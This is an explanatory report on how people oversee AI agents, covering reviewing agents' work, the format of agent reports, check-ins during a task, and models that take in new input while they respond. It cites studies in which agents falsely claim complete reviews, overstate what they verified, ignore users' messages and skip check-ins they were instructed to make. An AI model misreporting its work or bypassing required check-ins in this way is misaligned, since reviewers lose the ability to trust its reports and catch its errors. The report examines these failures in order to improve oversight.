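Which outputs people review can matter as much as how many. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that uses two agents to extract clinical trial results into a table and flags cells for review, largely where the agents disagree. The flagged cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random raised it only to 93.0%. (The random figure is optimistic, because reaching it would require the reviewer to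 fix every error they saw.) Reaching 98% meant reviewing 63% of the table.

Reviewing an agent's work afterward requires some signal of where the errors are. If an agent reports a complete review when it skipped half the files, the reviewer loses that signal and has to either trust all of the work or check all of it.

### A report that someone can check

Suppose the manager asks an agent to find a venue for the offsite. A weak report might read:

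> I've found the perfect venue! Mill House is available, accessible and within budget, so everything is ready to go.

After exactly the same work, the agent could have written:

> I recommend Mill House for May 14–15. I assumed twelve people, based on the team calendar, and a budget of $5,000, based on last year's offsite. I checked that the venue is free on both dates (its email of March 3 is attached) and that the quote is $4,600 (page 2 of the attached PDF). I haven't confirmed wheelchair access. The website mentions a ramp, but the venue hasn't answered my question about the bedrooms. I contacted only six of the 40 venues on your list, and I haven't looked at trains. It's your decision whether to pay the $500 non-refundable deposit by Friday, and I haven't paid it.

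The second report takes longer to read, but the manager can correct the headcount immediately and check the price by opening one file. It also shows that "accessible" in the first report was a guess based on a ramp. That guess is an example of the most common error in Yang and colleagues' cases, in which an agent does real work and then claims more than it established.

Yang and colleagues recommend a similar format for code. Each claim of success should include the version checked, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. The agent should have reported that the stand-in test passed and that startup in the real program still needed checking.

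The paper doesn't test whether reports like this help readers make better decisions. The study of programmers judging assertions found that more explanation doesn't always help. A reader might also trust a neat list of checks without opening any of the attachments.

The headings alone won't make an agent honest either. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, but the agents still falsely claimed completeness for more than half of the incomplete ones. The software around the agent could fill in facts such as which files the agent opened directly from the log, so that the reader doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

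An agent can also be too cautious, avoiding false claims by describing everything as unconfirmed, which leaves the manager to redo the work. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving graders three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. A good grader should give all three the same credit for the work and the accurate one the highest score for reporting.

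## Shared plans and check-ins during an agent's work

An agent's mistakes may take effect before anyone reads its report. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch an agent's errors, so people need to supervise it while it works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work, and put most of their effort into preparing the job and reviewing the result.

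Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did. Developers at other companies hesitated to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and went through what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, which partly explains why the answers fall into these four kinds:

| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What was hard |
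|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | They felt they had little real control and knew little about how the agent worked |
| Planning with the agent | Drafted designs together, split jobs into small pieces, sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves | Judging how much detail the agent needed and putting it into words |
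| Watching it work | Glanced at logs and looked out for runs that took suspiciously long | The agent's stated reasons could be wrong, and redirecting it often failed |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | They hadn't written the code, and had to reread it after every fix |

One developer illustrated the problem of detail with a route from X to Y that includes a break at T. An agent may write code that always stops at T, whereas a good programmer would make the length of the stop adjustable.

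The developers probably watched their agents so little because they gave them small jobs, which typically took less than about a minute. People who hand over a whole day's work might behave differently.

Most of the shortcuts the paper documents concern the final review. Developers skimmed and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also trusted agents more in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works". Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers.

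Several developers also treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Relying on the plan this way works only if developers can spot its flaws and the agent then follows it.

### One task from plan to payment

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that lets the person and the agents share control throughout a job. Here is how it might handle the offsite:

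1. **The plan.** A coordinating model called the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a list of steps in plain language and assigns each one to an agent that browses the web, writes code or handles files.
2. **The edit.** The manager changes "find venues for twelve" to "fourteen", because the contractors are coming, and adds a step in which the manager picks from a shortlist. Nothing runs until the manager accepts the plan.
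3. **The work.** The Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is finished and whether the plan still makes sense. The manager can pause it, take over the browser to log in to a booking site, and hand control back.
4. **The milestone.** The manager receives three venues and chooses one. Without the added step this pause might never happen, because the Orchestrator's instructions are to involve the user only for clarification, or for help after the other agents have failed.
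5. **The change of course.** Half the team turns out to be away in May, so the manager moves the offsite to June. The Orchestrator proposes a new plan, which the manager has to approve. The venues' capacity and location still hold, but the agents must check prices and dates again.
6. **The payment.** Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Scrolling goes ahead, uploading a file needs approval, and a second model judges the cases in between. Clicking a button is one of those, so that model decides whether to ask the manager before the agent pays the deposit.

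The last step works much like the approval prompts in Claude Code. The milestone requires a different kind of judgment, because the manager compares three venues instead of working out what a single click will do.

### What the help was worth

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files. They used a language model to simulate the user.

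| GPT-4o agents | Correct |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user running on a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user who had notes on each task | 51.9% |

The agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks in the last condition, so the gain seems to require little help. The paper describes these results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person could step in at any time.

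The improvement with the simulated user seems to overstate how much a real user would help. The user's notes included a plan, written by a person, for solving each question, and a manager who wants help with an offsite doesn't usually have the solution already. The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever the agents gave none, which happened in 18% of tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from those answers. Magentic-UI running on o4-mini without any user scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions, so switching to a better model may have helped about as much as adding the smarter simulated user.

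The study with real people had 12 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show whether involvement improved the results. Each participant ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing the cost of aquarium tickets and annual passes. They often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences, but three were disappointed when the system didn't integrate their changes. Half thought it was unnecessary to approve an item before it went into a shopping cart, though several wanted more clarifying questions. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

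The participants found the system easy to use, but only five of the 12 said they would like to use it frequently. Their main complaint was that it was slow.

### Removing the turns

Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, let the person and the agent work in the same document or notebook. Either can edit it or send a message at any time, and the agent gets a notification when something changes. (The next section covers models that take in new information while they respond.)

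Shao and colleagues first tested this with a user simulated by GPT-4o, who had hidden preferences and knowledge about each task. The agent and user had 30 steps to finish. The table compares a GPT-4o agent working alone with a version that takes its teammate into account when planning. The researchers scored quality only for finished work, so the last column multiplies quality by the share of tasks finished, which counts unfinished work as zero.

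| Task | | Finished | Quality if finished | Quality counting all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Alone | 87% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| | With simulated user | 74% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Writing a survey of related research | Alone | 96% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| | With simulated user | 97% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Data analysis | Alone | 99% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | With simulated user | 89% | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Collaboration improved the finished work, but for two of the three types of task, the unfinished work cancelled out the gain. In data analysis, this happened with all four models tested. Results were more mixed in travel planning, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the simulated user even after counting the tasks it failed to finish. Many failures happened because the agent ignored the user's messages.

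Teams with real people got better results. In 150 sessions with 99 people, every team finished the task because the participants made sure it did. Users preferred the joint result to the agent's solo result for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of research surveys.

The solo agent had only the original request, so these preferences partly reflect how much people had left out of that request. People may also favor work they helped make. The win rates don't account for the time they spent on it. Users were least satisfied with the process for research surveys, rating it 3.06 out of 5, because they had firm ideas about how to organize the papers and often had to give step-by-step instructions.

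Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of turns directly by giving professional travel planners and data analysts two versions of the same GPT-4o agent. One version allowed free interaction, and the other required the person and the agent to alternate.

| | Alternating turns | Free interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning: quality | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Travel planning: satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.95 |
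| Data analysis: quality | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Data analysis: satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.25 |

This study separates the effect of the format from that of the model more cleanly than most. Free interaction made people noticeably happier, but the work was only slightly better. In each task, 14 of 20 people (70%) preferred the free version. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time, though the same result in both tasks makes chance less likely. The alternating version was also stricter than ordinary chat, because it locked the person's screen during the agent's turn and had no way to stop the agent.

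### Deciding when to check in

Letting people and agents interact freely doesn't settle when the agent should involve the person. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant approach in current agents. Shukla, Feng and Wang report in *Hedwig* (2026) that 81% of the 48 people in that study preferred checkpoints along the way. They also surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The engineers' most common worry was subtle bugs that get through review.

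Hedwig is a coding agent that tries to learn each developer's preferences. Some rules are absolute. If the developer forbids changes to a certain folder, the software around the model blocks them whatever the model decides. For other actions, Hedwig calculates a score from 13 features, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. It uses logistic regression, which has the form

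$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{13}x_{13})}}$$

Each $x$ is a feature, each $w$ is its weight, and $b$ is a starting value. Hedwig adjusts the weights after every decision the developer makes. In the paper's example, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead, but Hedwig marks them for the developer to inspect later. If an action scores below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks the developer.

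Suppose the expression in brackets comes to 2.5 for some edit. The score is then 0.92, so Hedwig does not check in with the developer. If a few later refusals lower the expression to −1.5, the score falls to 0.18 and Hedwig checks in. The model can also pause on its own when it is unsure or faces a design choice. In a demonstration with two related tasks, Hedwig checked in four times during the first and only three times during the second, because it reused the developer's earlier answer about a design choice.

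The lower threshold looks risky. Hedwig learns from approvals and refusals, so a score of 0.25 means there is roughly a 25% chance that the developer would approve the change, yet Hedwig makes it anyway. Horvitz's decision rule would set the threshold according to how bad a mistake would be. Hedwig's features partly account for this, but its threshold is the same for fixing a typo in a comment as for changing a payment system. Tired developers who approve changes without checking them could also skew Hedwig's scores.

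Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They trained it on 20 made-up decisions by one of the developers, then gave it two small programming tasks with 11 operations in total. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which operations needed a check-in. For comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code with each developer's preferences written out as instructions.

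| Simulated developer | System | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made | Unneeded check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None needed | 0 |

Hedwig made every required check-in, but it hardly reduced them for the permissive developer. Claude Code skipped two check-ins that its written instructions required. Each row is a single run, and the researchers left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which would also have given the developer a chance to object. No real developer took part, so the test doesn't show whether people would read the check-ins or find them useful.

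### Do people notice a bad plan?

Sharing a plan protects the manager only if the manager can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. The assistant's bookings and payments were simulated.

Each person worked on six everyday tasks, three with flawed original plans and three with good ones. One group could only look at the plan and the result. A second could edit the plan before the assistant started, and a third could correct each step as it ran. The fourth could both edit the plan and correct the steps.

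| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct: no control | Correct: edited plan | Correct: controlled steps | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
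| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 87% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The trust figures come from the group with no control, whose members trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones. Their trust therefore had almost nothing to do with a plan's quality. The researchers suggest that the flawed plans looked convincing because they were clear and logical and covered most of the request.

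The credit card plan usually led to the right result, so "flawed" is a somewhat harsh label for it. The currency plan is a better test. It put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so the assistant always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. The tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but most people who could edit the plan didn't fix it.

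Editing also made some plans worse. The good plans already had the highest possible score, so edits couldn't raise it. But success on the alarm task also fell, from 95% to 75%, when people could edit the plan but not correct the steps.

Controlling the steps helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even then, more than three-quarters of the results were wrong. Across all six tasks, control over the plan, the steps or both made no significant difference to the number of correct results, but it made the work more demanding and people less confident.

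People judged results somewhat better than plans. In the group with no control, participants judged results correctly 66% of the time, compared with 54% if they had trusted every result. They judged plans correctly 51% of the time, compared with 50% if they had trusted every plan. On this evidence, checking plans instead of results could be less effective.

However, participants were following an unfamiliar format for someone else's invented errands, and people may be more critical of plans for their own projects. Claude Code's users rejected its plans far more often than its permission prompts, although that doesn't show they rejected the right plans. Participants also couldn't change the plan once the work had started, so a person who noticed the missing transaction halfway through couldn't add it. Magentic-UI allows that kind of correction.

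Asking people to identify a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance, so the format of the review may help too. The manager would probably learn more from seeing assumptions such as "fourteen people, two nights, no flights" at the top of the plan than from reading ten steps.

### The case for fewer check-ins

If an agent rarely makes mistakes, stopping it often is a waste of time. A simple model shows how the best interval changes. Suppose a check-in costs $c$ minutes, the agent goes wrong at a rate of $\lambda$ times per minute, and the person catches every mistake at the next check-in. With a check-in every $T$ minutes, a mistake wastes about $T/2$ minutes of work on average, so the cost per minute is

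$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}$$

If a check-in takes five minutes and the agent makes one mistake every ten hours, the best interval between check-ins is about 77 minutes. If the agent improves to one mistake every 40 hours, the interval doubles to about 155 minutes. Under this model, better agents need less frequent check-ins, but the result depends on the assumptions that mistakes can be undone and that people always notice them. A non-refundable deposit still needs a check before payment, no matter how rarely the agent makes mistakes.

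The experiments also support this side. Collaboration with a simulated user left more work unfinished, and giving the 248 participants control over plans and steps didn't significantly improve results. In the Upwork-based test, coding agents that could ask questions throughout the job did worse than those that asked only at the start. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

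In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a middle course between full autonomy and constant supervision. They want agents to stop and let the person decide at "control points", where the work could go in different directions or the agent is about to commit to something. The agent would handle the details in between. They propose measuring how well this works by changing an agent's direction at a control point and comparing what it does next with what the person intended. That test would be useful because agents in both Magentic-UI and Collaborative Gym sometimes ignored what people told them.

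Wang and colleagues also argue that people will still need to be involved as agents improve, because larger jobs involve more decisions, and many of these depend on personal taste or on facts that only one person or organization knows. They offer no experiment to support this, but it fits what Magentic-UI's users did. Users sometimes took over because the agent was slow or had made a mistake, which a better model could fix. At other times they wanted to make a choice themselves or keep their passwords private. A more capable agent may find venues without help, but someone would still have to tell it that the team went to the coast last year and would rather go somewhere else.

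## Models that take in new information while they respond

A person can steer an agent partway through a job only if the agent can take in new information while it works. Suppose a model has spent three minutes planning an offsite for twelve people when the manager remembers that two contractors are also coming. In ordinary chat, the manager can either wait for the plan and then correct it, or stop the model and start again. It would be quicker to add the new headcount to the model's reasoning and let it continue.

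### Changing the facts while a model reasons

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested how well this works. They first recorded how long a model reasoned about a maths or programming problem when nobody disturbed it. Then they cut the reasoning off at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, inserted some text and let the model continue. They tried three kinds of interruption:

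| Interruption | What the model received | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | A marker that ended its reasoning | It kept reasoning inside the answer, which could be ten times its usual length |
| Request to hurry | An instruction to answer faster | On hard problems it sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30% |
| Update | A changed fact | It doubted or ignored the change, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late |

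Models that had to stop early generally gave worse answers than models that stopped late. The models that stopped early also gave surprisingly long answers. In programming problems, they kept working through the problem in code comments. Someone who presses an "answer now" button may therefore wait longer than they expected.

The updates most resemble the manager's situation. Wu and colleagues changed a fact in a standard problem, then supplied the correct one partway through the model's response. In one problem, a jury scores each band from 0 to some maximum, and the update changes the lowest score to 1. One model reread the problem, quoted the correction and then went back and forth about which range was right. The researchers call this self-doubt, and a language model classified roughly 80% of the errors after updates this way.

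A short addition helped a lot. After the update, the researchers inserted a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier maths collections and reduced it on harder maths and programming. Part of the trouble, then, seems to be that models don't know whether to trust a user's words when they turn up in the middle of the reasoning. Models trained on alternating turns have little reason to expect them there. (Some suspicion is healthy, since a model that believed any text labelled as an update would be easy to hijack.)

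When an update works, it can save a lot of time. If a model has done a fraction $X$ of its reasoning and has to start again, and the second attempt is as long as the first, the total is

$$1 + X$$

times the original length. For an update at the 90% mark, that is 190%. With the extra sentence, the model GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% on programming problems, and its accuracy was about the same whenever the update came. These problems took it more than six minutes on average, so accepting a late update instead of restarting would save nearly five minutes.

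GPT-OSS was the best case, though. Qwen3 remained fragile on programming problems even with the extra sentence. The main results also come from fairly small, downloadable models, because companies with closed models didn't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. Each test had a single, clearly worded update, whereas a real manager might send several that partly contradict each other.

Agents have an additional problem, because they may already have acted on the old facts. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes tests in which a user changed the request while an agent was working on a website. Larger models did better when the change came later in the job, while smaller models did worse. A late change requires the agent to undo earlier actions as well as rethink its plan. For example, if it has filled in a booking form for twelve people and the group size then changes, it has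 to notice that the form still has the old number.

Voice models that can listen while they talk also often fail to use new information that arrives while they are answering. *EchoChain* (2026) interrupts such models in the middle of an answer with information that should change it. None of the models passed more than half of the 200 conversations. A comparison with matching conversations without overlapping speech indicates that the interruption itself caused a substantial share of the failures.

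### Listening in slices of a fifth of a second

An interaction model is trained to receive input and produce output at the same time, without fixed turns. In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab announced TML-Interaction-Small, an interaction model that handles audio, video and text. Engineers use the term "full-duplex" for a system that can listen and speak at once, like a telephone.

The model divides time into 200-millisecond slices. In each slice, it processes 200 milliseconds of audio and video, then generates the same length of output, which may be silence. Although the person experiences two overlapping streams, the model receives a single sequence of alternating input and output slices, which includes any pauses and interruptions.

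The interaction model can take in new input every 0.2 seconds, or 150 times during a 30-second spoken reply, while a turn-based model can't take in any until it finishes or someone stops it. If the interaction model's reply includes "for twelve people" six seconds in and the manager says "fourteen", the correction can affect the remaining 24 seconds.

However, the model doesn't get a chance to think each of the 150 times it can hear something. At an ordinary speaking rate, each slice has room for about half a word. The model has to be fast enough to keep up, and Thinking Machines Lab says its larger models are currently too slow.

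It uses two models. The fast one interacts with the user, and when a request needs more thought, it sends the whole conversation to a slower model that reasons, searches or uses tools in the background. Meanwhile, the fast model can answer questions and take new input. When results come back, it tries to bring them up at a suitable moment.

When planning the offsite, the fast model could discuss dates while the slow one compared venues. But if the manager changed the headcount, the slow model would have to revise work it had already begun, which Wu and colleagues found difficult for reasoning models. The company reports no test of that kind. It does report a test with tools, but OpenAI, which uses a test of the same name, says the speakers correct themselves while still making the request.

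Because the model runs continuously, it can also speak without waiting for its turn. A user could ask it to interrupt when they say something wrong, or to remind them to breathe every four seconds. A turn-based voice model would agree to the second request, then stay silent until the user spoke again.

### What the benchmarks found

Thinking Machines Lab compared its model with several commercial ones. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 appears twice in the table because it can reason for different amounts of time before it speaks.

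| | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal effort | GPT-realtime-2.0, highest effort | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s | 0.57 s |
| Interaction quality | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Audio MultiChallenge | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 |

A delay of 0.40 seconds is much shorter than 1.18 seconds, but Gemini's was only 0.57 seconds. The lead in interaction quality is more impressive. That score comes from FD-bench, a benchmark that plays recorded audio to the model and checks how it handles interruptions, listeners who say "uh huh", people talking to someone else and background speech. A good model stops for interruptions and carries on through the rest. Because the audio is recorded, the speakers can't react to what the model says.

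Audio MultiChallenge tests intelligence and the ability to follow instructions in spoken conversations. GPT-realtime-2.0 at its highest effort setting got the best score. Compared with the same model at a lower setting, the extra thinking added 0.45 seconds to the delay and raised the score by almost 11 points, while interaction quality hardly changed. Many people would accept that delay for a better answer, though perhaps not when timing matters.

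Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, points out that much of this isn't new. Earlier full-duplex voice models, such as Moshi and PersonaPlex, already listened while they spoke, and full-duplex models in general can do live translation. Even with 200-millisecond slices, the company's demonstration sometimes has an uncomfortable lag of about half a second.

Goedecke's more serious criticism is that a model fast enough to work in slices can't be particularly intelligent, so attaching a strong reasoning model in the background was an easy way to get good scores. On a test of spoken reasoning problems, the system scored 75.7% without the background model and 96.5% with it, almost the same as GPT-realtime-2.0 with reasoning. Goedecke also accepts the charitable reading that any model quick enough for conversation needs some way to hand over hard problems. Both readings can be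 true. The high score comes from the two models together, and users get that performance only when the fast model identifies a problem as hard.

That recognition may be the weak point, since Goedecke notes that AI companies have struggled with systems in which a quick model decides what to pass on. Goedecke also wonders whether users will hear the fast model repeatedly retract what it just said as better answers arrive. The retracted answers would be a new kind of premature answer. The model would correct them sooner than a chatbot does, but the user would still have heard them and may have acted on them.

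Goedecke does consider the model's use of video and its size new. It has perhaps 40 times as many parameters as Moshi in total and twice as many in use at once.

### Later releases

OpenAI brought the same basic design to a much larger audience. Its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that became the default for ChatGPT's voice feature in July. The model passes harder questions to another model, at first GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while it waits for the answer. Users can choose how much the background model reasons.

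Older voice systems used a small program, called a turn detector, that estimated from silence when the user had finished speaking. If the estimate was too early, the system interrupted the user. GPT-Live can stay quiet while someone thinks. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that Speak, which makes a language tutor, found almost 80% fewer interruptions than with earlier turn-based systems, so learners had more time to think before the tutor replied.

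In this early result from a customer, reported in a product announcement, removing turns slowed the conversation down, contrary to what people might expect of interaction models. A system that can speak at any moment can also wait. The benefit doesn't carry over to typed chat, where users can already think for as long as they like before pressing send.

Developers got a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, on November 19. It lets users interrupt or add information at any time, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, a Chinese model released eleven days later, goes further. Users can add conditions to a background task, change it or cancel it while it is running, according to 凤凰网's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026). The manager needs this feature when the headcount changes. The published scores mostly cover conversation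 and tool use, so they don't establish how reliably a task can be changed partway through.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduces a general model that anyone can download, and Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, covers a smaller successor from November. Neither of these later releases is an interaction model.

### Typing at the same time

Most people type to AI models, and turns can overlap in text chat too. Kim, Chang and Bak (2025), in *Beyond Turn-taking*, first observed how people overlap when they chat with each other. Seven pairs planned a group retreat in ten minutes, choosing songs, dinners and films. They used a chat window that let each person see the other's words as they typed. Everyone started typing before their partner had finished. They answered questions early, typed "yeah" to show they were following, and deleted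 their own words when both were typing at once.

The researchers then trained a small Llama model to do the same and called it OverlapBot. It may answer a half-typed question or type "yeah" while the user is still writing. If the user starts typing during its reply, it deletes a short reply and writes a new one. Longer replies stay on the screen, cut off with an ellipsis.

Eighteen people talked with OverlapBot for ten minutes and with an ordinary chatbot for ten minutes, in random order, about anything they liked.

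| | Ordinary chat | OverlapBot |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a user's message | 62 | 43 |
| Average length of a chatbot's message | 178 | 133 |
| User's messages per minute | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot's messages per minute | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Users and the chatbot both wrote shorter messages and sent more of them. If we multiply the averages for a rough estimate, users wrote about as much text per minute as before, while the chatbot wrote about 50% more. Both were typing at once only 6% of the time.

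Participants described OverlapBot as quicker and more like talking to a person. Several liked being able to stop it by typing "okay" once they had what they needed. But one found its answers "significantly more impulsive" than the ordinary chatbot's and unsuited to elaborate discussion. Another compared it to an annoying friend who interrupts. A third felt pressure to finish quickly to keep up. Some said they worked out what they wanted to ask while typing.

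The short answers may have little to do with overlapping. Kim and colleagues trained OverlapBot partly on telephone conversations, which are full of brief remarks, and they attribute the short answers to this data. The ordinary chatbot was the same Llama model without that training, so the two chatbots differed in training as well as format. The study also had no task with right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether faster exchanges led to better or worse thinking.

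OverlapBot also answers early on purpose, guessing which film director the user means before the user has finished the question. A wrong guess does little harm when it is on screen for two seconds and the user can see it forming. However, Kim and colleagues didn't test whether deleting a guess stops the model from building on it later, as models did in the split-instruction experiments.

### Quick corrections and time to think

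The best argument for continuous input is that a person can correct a mistake before more work depends on it. The time this saves depends on the task. Catching a wrong headcount six seconds into a 30-second reply saves 24 seconds of listening, while catching it five minutes into a 40-minute venue search saves 35 minutes.

A stop button would also save most of those 35 minutes. But continuous input lets the model keep the useful part of its work, such as the list of venues that are free in May, without stopping everything else. This matters more the later the correction comes, but some models handle late corrections worst.

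For an interruption to help, the person also has to notice the mistake. Claude Code users can already interrupt, but they do so in fewer than one turn in ten. Many of an agent's mistakes never come up in conversation, so a manager who chats with the fast model may not hear about the access problem that the slow one overlooked. For decisions that can't be undone, a planned check-in still seems safer than relying on someone to interrupt at the right moment.

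Constant exchange may also leave less time for thought. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that GPT-Live's voice model can keep a conversation going for a short while but "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". They therefore adjusted how much the background model reasons and how long its outputs can be, among other things, to get results back sooner. They don't report how this affected the quality of the answers.

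A model can sometimes reason less with little loss of accuracy. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's intermediate answers and stops the reasoning once it accepts one. Average time fell from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, and correct answers fell from 654 to 652 out of 768. The system stopped early on a wrong answer 25 times, but in 23 of those cases the model would still have been wrong if it had continued. A conversational model that could tell when more reasoning wouldn't help would lose very little by answering quickly. However, the test used questions with definite answers, and a task like planning an offsite rarely has such a clear stopping point.

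People also need time to think. When researchers made people wait for an AI's suggestion, or give their own answer before seeing it, they followed its wrong suggestions less often. An interaction model could pause when the user asks, and GPT-Live will stay quiet on request. But the user would have to realize that a pause would help, whereas typed chat provides one by default.

A smoother conversation might make people less careful. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live says "mhmm" so "you know it's following along". That sound is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person, because voice models often failed to use corrections in *EchoChain*. If the manager says "fourteen" and hears "got it", the safest check is still to ask how many people the booking is for.

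None of the benchmarks for interaction models shows whether these models improve oversight, because the benchmarks measure timing and answer quality rather than whether people catch more errors. OpenAI also asked people to compare GPT-Live with its older voice mode, but those comparisons cover how pleasant and natural the conversation was. Enjoyment is a poor guide here, since free interaction in Collaborative Gym raised satisfaction more than quality.

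A direct test would give people work with the same unflagged flaws in both formats and count how many they fix. In *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers $100,000 grants for projects that include independent evaluations of real-time interaction. The lab also asks how people can steer agents on long jobs and get live updates from them, and notes that developers currently optimize agents to work without human feedback.

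Removing turns also makes a conversation harder to review afterwards. ChatGPT's display and parts of its analytics and safety systems still need separate messages, so Uberti and Malkani's team wrote software that infers who had the floor and divides the overlapping speech into turns. A short "mm hmm" usually disappears, and the wording, timing or even speaker of the newest message can change until the software finalizes it. This is harmless for most purposes. But if the manager said "wait" just as the agent said it was about to pay the deposit, a reviewer would want to know which came first, and the transcript may show a clearer order than there was in the conversation.
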